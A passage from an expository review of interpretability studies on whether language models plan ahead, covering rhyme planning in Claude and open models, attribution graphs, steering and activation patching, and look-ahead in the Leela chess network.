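A feature that meets both criteria is evidence of planning. If it encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, or if the later token is already in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there.

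In one task, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second value. It writes "sorted(marks", then a comma, and then an instruction that ends in "x[1]", where 1 refers to the second value because Python counts from 0. Features that promote "1" are already active eight tokens earlier, when the model is about to write the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so its code sorted the list the wrong way. In another task, the model has to form the largest number it can from a list of digits, and it begins by sorting them. Suppressing the features for "sort" made it write a loop that finds the largest single digit.

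Nainani and colleagues ran the test on 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 received neither label. They found no clear rule for which strategy the model used. It switched between the two on similar problems, and even from one token to the next within a program. It also improvised when it completed a rhyming couplet.

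The criteria are less strict than they look, because the three effects of suppression are not independent. Once suppression turns the comma into a closing bracket, the rest of the instruction cannot follow, so the "1" disappears whatever the suppressed feature represented. The test therefore depends heavily on identifying the feature correctly. Nainani and colleagues found some features that met both criteria even though most of the tokens those features promoted had nothing to do with the task. Suppressing random features equally strongly, as Hanna and Ameisen did in their own experiments, would show how often a program changes for unrelated reasons.

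Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled problems to the base model, which has no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If the six failures had been spread at random across the 24 problems, the chance of all six being planning problems would be about 1%. The planning problems may just be harder, though. On some of the problems it failed, the base model did show signs of planning, but towards the wrong token. On one, it had features for both the "2" that the correct formula needs and a minus sign that leads to a wrong formula. When the team suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

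Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans but does not create the ability to plan. The Qwen-3 results are also consistent with planning that begins before instruction tuning, since the base versions did slightly better than the tuned ones on a/an. However, they did much worse on "is", perhaps because instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

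## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in a rhyme. A model that ignores the rhyme until the last word may by then have written a line that no rhyming word can finish, so it helps to choose the word in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, does this. Their experiment made couplets a standard test of planning in language models. The small Gemma model that Nainani and colleagues later tested improvised its rhyme instead.

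The researchers gave the model the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and had it write the most likely token at each step. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the computation took place at the line break, before the model had written "His". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning jointly favouring "rabbit" at the end of the line.

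### Building an attribution graph

The team found this by tracing "rabbit" back through the network with an attribution graph, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Hanna and Ameisen's feature circuits for Qwen-3 are similar graphs.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, in this case one with 30 million features. According to the interpretability company Goodfire, each feature reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps rebuild the output of that layer and every later one. The features are then substituted for the MLPs, which gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret.

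As in the Qwen-3 circuits, error terms make up for what the transcoder misses, and the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) are kept as they were in the real model. This makes the paths from one feature to the next linear, so Lindsey and colleagues can split a feature's input into contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, each of which becomes an edge in the graph. They follow the edges backwards from the output "rabbit", remove the nodes that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so those results could not influence the grouping.

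### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

In the graph for the carrot couplet, features active on "it" at the end of the first line activate features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. Other features represent words that contain the "ab" sound in "grab". The candidate features then help activate features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit".

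"Rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break, so the model runs at least seven times after the break to write it. Attention heads can bring information from the line break to any later position, so the model does not have to work out the rhyme again on each run. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the model also stores important information on line breaks and punctuation in other tasks.

A second graph covers the word "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active in it, and they increased the activity of features that normally come before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit, and the graph suggests that the model produced "like" partly because it could lead to "rabbit".

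### Suppressing and replacing the planned word

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, and added features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

They then had the model rewrite the whole second line, and estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples per experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model also changed the words in the middle of the line so that it ended naturally in "habit".

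To find out where the plan takes effect, the team steered the model away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" at each token of the couplet in turn. Only steering at the line break affected the last word. The "green" feature came from another poem, and it also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text, even when misspelt. It therefore represents the word in general, and it seems to act as a plan because of where it is active.

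Finally, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. The published samples suggest that they tried both words on every poem, so 70% would be 35 of 50 lines, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

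### From these results to planning

The carrot couplet meets both conditions that Hanna and Ameisen later set for planning. The "rabbit" features cause the model to write "rabbit" several words later, and they shape the words that lead up to it. There are still other explanations to rule out.

The model had taken the rhyme into account by the line break. In the graph, features for the rhyme promote both "rabbit" and "habit", and the model used "habit" when the team suppressed "rabbit". The poem's topic would not explain "habit", which is unrelated to carrots. The topic probably helps to explain why "rabbit" was the stronger candidate, since any text about a carrot makes a rabbit more likely.

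The added word came last in most of the lines, and in the carrot couplet steering at other positions had no effect. If adding a strong "green" feature just made the model more likely to mention green, the word should turn up anywhere in the line, and steering at other positions should work too. These results are good evidence that the line break holds information about how the line will end.

The 70% figure measures how often the model ends the line with a word that researchers inserted at the line break, not how often it chooses such a word in advance itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their results do not show whether the model failed to plan in the other poems or the transcoder lacked features for the words it planned.

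Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that the model considers several alternatives. The model does represent both "rabbit" and "habit" and can use either, but this does not show that it searches, which would mean working out how a line might run towards each word and choosing the better one. A simpler account is that the rhyme and the topic each add to the candidates' scores, and the model writes towards the candidate with the highest score. On this account, the model represents a goal in advance, but not the steps that lead to it. The researchers ask how a model could represent more complex plans, since a fixed set of features for single words would not be enough.

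The added words often broke the rhyme. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", but the model still wrote a line that led up to it. Perhaps the rhyme matters mostly while the model is choosing candidate words, and much less while it writes the line. The team may also have added the feature so strongly that it overrode everything else.

### Weak points in the evidence

In some interventions, Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that direct effects before that layer would match the graph. After that layer, the real model could behave differently, and some of the graph's indirect chains may not exist in it. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. These changes are stronger evidence that the line break influences the last word than they are for the exact chain of features in between.

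The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it also cannot explain how the model finds the plan again when it reaches the end of the line. In a different task, where the model had to give the opposite of a word, the researchers found that one crucial step worked by changing where attention heads attend, which their method could not detect.

The researchers generally suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which does more than remove the plan for a word because it also pushes the model away from that word. Setting the features to zero, as Hanna and Ameisen did in Qwen-3, would be a better test of whether the model needs them.

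The sample is small and partly hand-picked. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the paper presents the successes. The random sample of 25 poems guards against this selection in the test of added words. However, the evidence about the word "like" and the test of every token position both come from the carrot couplet, so there is little support for the claim that only the line break matters.

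The 70% success rate also depends only on the last word, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of the line leads up to it. Among the published successes, "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" clearly leads up to its ending, but "who tried to be helpful and green" hardly does. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the published samples don't strictly match the stated criterion, and the feature may represent the animal more than the word. A better test would be to remove the last word and check whether another model can guess it from the rest of the line.

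Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it. They have looked for the effect in open models instead, with mixed results. For example, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, did not find it at the line break, but interprets this as a limit on where the finding holds rather than a refutation.

### Planned words in newer Claude models

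Anthropic returned to the question with a different tool in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their "Jacobian lens" turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words that it disposes the model to write, either next or later on. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state *h* at position *t* would change the final layer's hidden states at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

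*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t* over positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

word scores = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

Here *W*_U is the matrix in the model's output layer, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly at the start of a line even if the model only writes it at the end.

The team tried this on the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens also gives a direction in activation space for each word. When the researchers swapped only the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activations, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

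This is direct evidence that a newer model prepares for a planned word. The experiment is cleaner than the "green" one in one way, because "light" also rhymes with "night" and the model could plausibly have chosen it. But the team made the exchange at every token position, so the result doesn't show that a choice stored at the line break controls the rest of the line. The change they describe also covers only the last two words, and the new direction may have made "morning" more likely just because the word is associated with "light". The word "like" in the carrot couplet has no such link to rabbits, which makes it better evidence of writing towards a goal.

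The soldier couplet is a single example, and Gurnee and colleagues give no success rate for changing rhymes comparable to the one they report for questions with an unspoken intermediate step. They used the same kind of exchange on those questions, with 50 prompts per model. For example, when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has, exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The exchange produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

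They did use a larger set of poems to test what the lens can recover at the line break. It recovered the planned words substantially better than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state. The tuned lens, which fits a map at each layer to predict the model's next token, recovered almost nothing. The word after a line break usually gives little information about the rhyme, so a method trained to predict that word will tend to miss a plan for the end of the line. These results suggest that information about the coming rhyme is present in more than one couplet, but they don't show that the model uses it.

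A broader experiment shows that writing verse depends on the kind of representation the lens detects. The team deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 does, while its scores on tasks such as judging a text's sentiment barely changed. The loss of planned rhymes may explain part of the decline, but a sonnet also needs a theme and a consistent argument, and the deletion would have disrupted those too.

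## Rhyme planning in open models: which results repeat

Studies of rhyme planning in open models have reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found what they call a causally active planning site in only one. Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen-3 plans forward but not backward when it completes a couplet, and Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B improvises. Jacopin (*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, 2026) first presented his results on two small models as a replication of the Claude 3.5 Haiku finding, but later withdrew an important part of that claim.

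Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they changed inside the model, where they changed it, and what they counted as success.

| Study | What they changed | Where | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Added the average difference between two groups of rhymes | Last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better | The new rhyme appears, and the rest of the line leads up to it |
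| Hanna and Ameisen | Transcoder features for rhyme sounds | End of the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the altered line makes it likelier |
| Ma and Rui | The whole hidden state, copied from a prompt with another rhyme | Last word of the first line and the line break, separately | The new rhyme appears |
| Jacopin | Transcoder features for a word or a group of rhymes | Every token of the prompt in turn | The added word becomes likelier as the next word |
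| Nainani and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder features for a later word | Earlier tokens where those features are active | The later word disappears and the words before it change |

### Steering towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night". They computed steering vectors from 85 of the lines in each family, using the same averaging method as for "elephant" and "whale", and kept the other 20 for testing. They then added a vector at a single token and had the steered model write 1,000 second lines for each pair of families.

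In nearly all of the 23 models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct rhyme. The clear exceptions were Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models that seldom rhymed even without steering.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. One second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", written to rhyme with "brick". If the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the model should supply a rhyming word such as "trick" more often than chance, even without "brick" in the text. All 23 models did this. Steered lines led up to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led up to the original one.

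The 70% success rate for Haiku had no test of this kind. However, a line's topic can also predict its rhyme. A line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness will often end in "light" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme. The steering vectors average over many such lines, so they may encode some of the topic as well as the rhyme. Steering between rhyme families with matched topics would show how much topic contributes to the effect.

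Maar and colleagues also examined how the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B changes its rhyme when steered. When they steered the "brick" couplet towards rhymes with "pain", the model's preferred ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Two attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Giving these heads their steered outputs in an otherwise unsteered model reproduced between 59% and 93% of the change in preference in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually contributed significantly only towards the end of the second line. In these examples, the model seems to prepare for the rhyme over the last few words rather than from the start of the line.

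### Qwen-3 changes the rhyme but barely prepares for it

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in Qwen-3. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% if a matching vowel sound counts as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid." The circuit behind "laid" showed little planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line became active. These made attention heads attend to the end of the first line and bring forward features for the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led to "laid".

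To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. In the larger models, about 40% of the resulting lines rhymed fully with the other couplet, and up to 60% matched its vowel. Even without steering, the 14B model wrote full rhymes only 60% of the time, so 40% is a better result than it seems. The automatic search for rhyme features also missed many of them, so some of the original rhyme probably remained.

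Steering changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, but a changed line does not necessarily lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case, so overall the altered line was hardly a better lead-up than the original, although the results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly towards backward planning.

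This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models and found that the models' lines did lead up to the rhyme. But the model had different information in the two experiments. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model still had a strong cue to the new rhyme when it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, so the model could use only the words in between. Both results could be right if those words slightly favour the rhyme but the model hardly relies on them when it also has the stronger cue.

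Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation over short distances. In a small minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote that word. For example, a "night" feature was active just before the model wrote "in the night". They used features of this kind to steer the models on 100 unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the feature's word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few continuations contained the word, led up to it and made sense all at once.

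### Two small models and a mistaken site

Gemma-2-2B finishes the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues looked for planning at every step before the last word and found no features that met both of their criteria. The circuit for "habit" combined features for speech sounds with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the final step.

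This experiment used one couplet, and its criteria for planning require a feature that promotes a particular later word. A model that carried forward the sound of the rhyme, but no specific word, would count as improvising here and as planning in Maar and colleagues' experiment.

Jacopin tested Llama 3.2 1B and the base version of Gemma 2 2B. He used four-line prompts that stop just before the last rhyme, such as "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability that Gemma would write "around" next stayed near 5 in 100 million except when he made this change at the last token of the prompt, which raised it to 46%.

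The sharp peak resembles the one in Haiku, but it occurs at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. Adding an "around" feature there makes "around" more likely as the next word. This would also happen in a model that never plans, so the peak is not evidence of planning, and Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this case.

In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper to acknowledge that his site differs from Haiku's. He reported that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in either model, and dropped his claim to be first. In his September follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation*, he again found no effect at the line break in any pair of rhymes he tested. He also found that features that anticipate the rhyme are not concentrated at the line break.

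Jacopin had tried six other methods, including activation patching and several other ways of choosing transcoder features, and none produced the intended rhyme. These failures don't show that such methods cannot detect rhyme planning, because he applied them at the last token of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues succeeded by steering at the last word of an earlier line. Jacopin now limits his conclusion to the methods he tested.

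The transcoders in Jacopin's follow-up were 10 to 2,000 times narrower than the one for Haiku, so they may lack features for planned words. Activation patching avoids this problem because it replaces the entire hidden state.

### Patching the line break in three model families

Ma and Rui first collected each model's completions of 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, which comes on average eight tokens after the line break. They then compared the accuracy of a probe at the line break with one at the first token of the second line. If rhyme information simply faded with distance, the later probe should do at least as well, because it is closer to the rhyme.

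In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break did clearly better. The gap rose from 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The probe results alone would suggest that all three families learn to plan at the line break once they are large enough.

To check whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word. One prompt reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", with a line break after the comma, and the other replaces "fright" with "fear". They patched the hidden state at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" run and sampled 20 completions. A completion counted as a success if it rhymed with "fear", as "someone would appear" does.

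The table gives the success rate when they replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. The smallest Qwen3 reached 7% there but only 1% at the rhyme word, so rates this low probably reflect chance.

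Patching the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because control over the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked throughout the network and patching the line break never did, so these models continue to use the rhyme word itself.

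The 63% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, mainly because the test used only five prompt pairs, whose success rates ranged from 40% to 90%. But the handoff doesn't depend on those five pairs. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break in layers 30 to 40, using vectors from ten rhyme families, the model produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases. Replacing the rhyme word's state with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme, so general disruption does not explain the patching results.

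### The five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched the top ones together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

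Some of that effect could have come from other information that reached the heads in the "fear" run. To isolate the rhyme word's contribution, Ma and Rui used path patching. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the unchanged "fright" prompt and inserted only those saved outputs. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the entire state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

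The 90% figure is less precise than it looks, since both rates come from the same five pairs. Ma and Rui also tried several numbers of heads, and the rate was highest with five heads and fell to 32% with fifteen. Still, the comparison with random heads makes it fairly clear that a small group of heads can carry the rhyme to the line break.

It's less clear how much the model depends on that route. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. The model did badly only when both were blocked. With either one available, it still rhymed and planned well, though its lines led up to the rhyme best when it had both. The line break can therefore determine the rhyme, but the model can also use the rhyme word directly.

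### When looking back is not planning

Changing the last word of a couplet's first line can change the rhyme in the second line even if the writer planned nothing in advance. Someone improvising the second line can write most of it without thinking about the rhyme, then look back at "fright" and pick "night". If somebody had changed "fright" to "fear" before they looked back, they would have picked "near".

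Patching the rhyme word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the text. The 76% result for Qwen3-32B therefore shows that the model uses the rhyme word to rhyme, as any model that rhymes reliably must. It does not show when the model chose its own rhyme. Even a small model may have a mechanism for looking back at the rhyme word. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* describes a "phoneme mover head" in Llama-3.2-1B, an attention head that promotes information about sounds during rhyming tasks.

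A model that looks back at the earlier rhyme word may still be planning. While writing the second word of the line, it could read "fright", settle on "night", and then choose the words that lead up to it. It would not have to store anything at the line break, because it can still read "fright" later. So the lack of a handoff in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B does not prove that they improvise.

A handoff also does not prove that a model plans. The heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B attend mostly to the rhyme word, three of them almost exclusively, and patching the MLPs at the line break had no effect. These results are consistent with the heads simply copying the sound "-ight" to a later position for the model to use when it reaches the last word. Ma and Rui also supply the opening words of the second line in their prompts and score only the rhyme, so their experiment cannot show whether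 the model chooses the words before the rhyme to lead up to it.

Changing the rhyme information for only part of the line would help to separate planning from looking back. A researcher could make "fright" look like "fear" while the model writes the first half of the line, then restore it. If the model only looks back at the end, the first half should stay much the same and the line should still rhyme with "fright". If it plans, the first half should lead towards a rhyme with "fear", perhaps so strongly that the line becomes hard to finish with "night". The researcher could measure how well the first half leads to a "fear" rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word, as Maar and colleagues did.

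Researchers can also change the planned word while keeping the rhyme. A first line may set the rhyme sound "-ight" without determining whether the second ends in "light" or "night". If a representation at the line break makes one of these words more likely than the other, it contains more than the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried this on the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

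The result for Gemma 3 27B is the best evidence so far that an open model can represent a particular rhyme word at the line break, but it comes from a single test line. Maar and colleagues also built the vectors from first lines that strongly suggested "light" or "night", so the vectors may again encode a topic that makes one of the words more likely.

### Planning in every model, or in one

Maar and colleagues count a representation as forward planning if it comes before the goal word and encodes some property of it. The hidden state at "fright" qualifies because it encodes the later word's sound. A model that reads the rhyme from "fright" therefore meets this standard whether or not it has chosen a rhyme in advance. Maar and colleagues also chose the position and layer where steering worked best for each model. Ma and Rui looked for a causal effect at the line break, which models that read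 the rhyme from the original word do not have.

The measurements agree where the experiments overlap. Maar and colleagues also compared the two positions, and steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 models, which is why they found this effect in one model instead of two. The researchers' disagreement is mostly about which of these effects to call planning.

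The handoff in Gemma 3 27B is the best-supported result, since two teams found it with different prompts, and one of them used both patching and steering. The evidence for Gemma 2 9B comes from one team. Size alone cannot explain which models have the handoff, because Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Nor can the tokenization of punctuation alone. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and show no handoff.

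The evidence supports only a weaker form of the claim that planning is universal. In all 23 models, the words leading up to the second line's rhyme fit it better than chance, though shared topics may explain part of this. The more detailed work on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-3 suggests that models usually prepare for the rhyme only in a short phrase near the end of the line. That would still be backward planning, but over a much shorter distance than in the carrot couplet, where the planned word "rabbit" influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line.

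None of these experiments has convincingly shown an open model choosing a word at the line break and writing the whole line towards it. Narrow transcoders may explain some of the failures, but they can't explain Ma and Rui's results on Qwen3 and Llama-3, which didn't involve transcoders. Haiku may differ from these models in size, training or both. The largest open model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether larger open models plan their rhymes as Haiku seems to.

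## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Researchers who looked for rhyme planning had to guess where a model might store its plan, and they disagreed partly because they tested different places. Chess narrows the choice because every move ends on a particular square, and the network inside Leela Chess Zero keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for future moves in the activations for the squares where those moves would end. They found evidence of look-ahead in this network, which its developers had trained to play well rather than to study planning.

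### A network that learns from search

The full engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations. The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the policy to choose which moves to try and the value to judge the resulting positions. It returns more often to moves that turn out well, and finally plays the move it has visited most. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without this search. On its own, the network chooses a move in a single forward pass, so any look-ahead they found must happen inside it.

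Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as large as the smallest GPT-2. It has 64 positions, one per square, and every square can attend to every other. After the last layer, the policy head computes two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there (*a*) and one for moves that end there (*b*). The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is the product of the two:

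score(*s* → *t*) = *a*_s · *b*_t

Only a move's start and landing squares affect its score directly, so relevant information from other squares has to reach one of those two through attention. This design led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also represent later moves on the squares those moves involve.

As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the policy head learns to imitate the search. The engine plays against itself, and for each position it records the number of visits *N*(*m*) that the search gave to each move *m*. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities *p*(*m*) towards each move's share of the visits:

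π(*m*) = *N*(*m*) / total visits

loss = −Σ π(*m*) log *p*(*m*)

The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

A search examines many positions before choosing a move, and the network has to predict the search's result in one pass. Training therefore rewards the network for looking ahead, if it can do so. But training rewards recognizing patterns just as much, so we cannot tell from the training method which of the two the network learned.

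### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

One of the team's positions is the puzzle described earlier, in which White sacrifices the knight on g6 and then mates by moving the rook from d4 to h4. Chess players would call this mate in two, because White moves twice. In the papers on Leela, the mate on White's next turn is the third move, two plies after the decision, because Black's reply also counts as a move.

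Look-ahead should be easiest to detect in positions where simple rules fail. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They removed the easy ones using a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was likely only one sensible reply. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. Cruz, who reused these puzzles, gives the weak network's thresholds as 5% and 70%, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain.

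Activation patching also required an altered board for each puzzle. The team generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They wanted a change that spoils the winning move for a reason that simple rules would not detect, so it had to push Leela's probability for the move below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. An enemy pawn that directly attacks the landing square usually fails this test, because it affects the weak network as well. The team also discarded changes that made the position clearly better for the player to move, since these often create a new and stronger move. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

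Leela normally receives the last eight board states, so changing the current board would have required changing the earlier ones to match. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning the network to work from the current board alone, which did not make it weaker.

### The square where the rook will land

The team ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board. In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ only at h6, so patching h6 necessarily has the largest effect in an early layer. In the late layers, the largest effect is at g6, where the knight lands and where the policy head reads the move's score. In the middle layers, h4 matters most. Neither the knight's move nor the alteration involves h4, which matters because of the rook's move two plies later.

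The same pattern holds on average across the 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. The log odds of a probability *p* are

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Reducing its log odds by 1.88 lowers the probability to 13%. The same reduction would lower a probability of 90% to 58%.

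For comparison, the team excluded the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These maximum effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. Taking the maximum favours the other squares, but the third move's landing square still had more than three times the effect.

Jenner and colleagues found a similar pattern in the value head when they measured the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. Information stored on the third move's square therefore affects Leela's estimate of who is winning as well as its choice of move. The value and policy heads share all 15 layers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

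### From the third move's square to the first

If Leela uses the rook's move to choose the knight's, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. This head's attention pattern is a 64 × 64 table of numbers that set how much each square draws on every other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of those 4,096 numbers was for how much the first move's landing square draws on the third move's landing square.

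They then set that single number to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. The intervention is very precise, since it changes only one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries. The result is good evidence that L12H12 carries information from the later move to the earlier one. But the effect is this large in only a minority of puzzles, and other heads may carry this information in the rest.

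Another group of heads seems to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the knight's move, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. Suppose the third move puts a rook on h4. If Leela computes what the rook could do there, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to the squares it would attack. The team blocked this flow in the heads that match the piece making the third move, but left open the connection back to the square the piece comes from, so that Leela could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, where there are still consequences to compute. In 60% of these, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow from a random square, had little effect.

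### Reading the third move with a probe

The team designed their probe to resemble the attention score in L12H12. It receives the activations *h* of every square, together with the first move's landing square *t*₁, and predicts the landing square of the third move:

P(*t*₃ = *y*) = softmax over *y* of (*h*_y · *U*ᵀ*V* *h*_t₁ + *c*)

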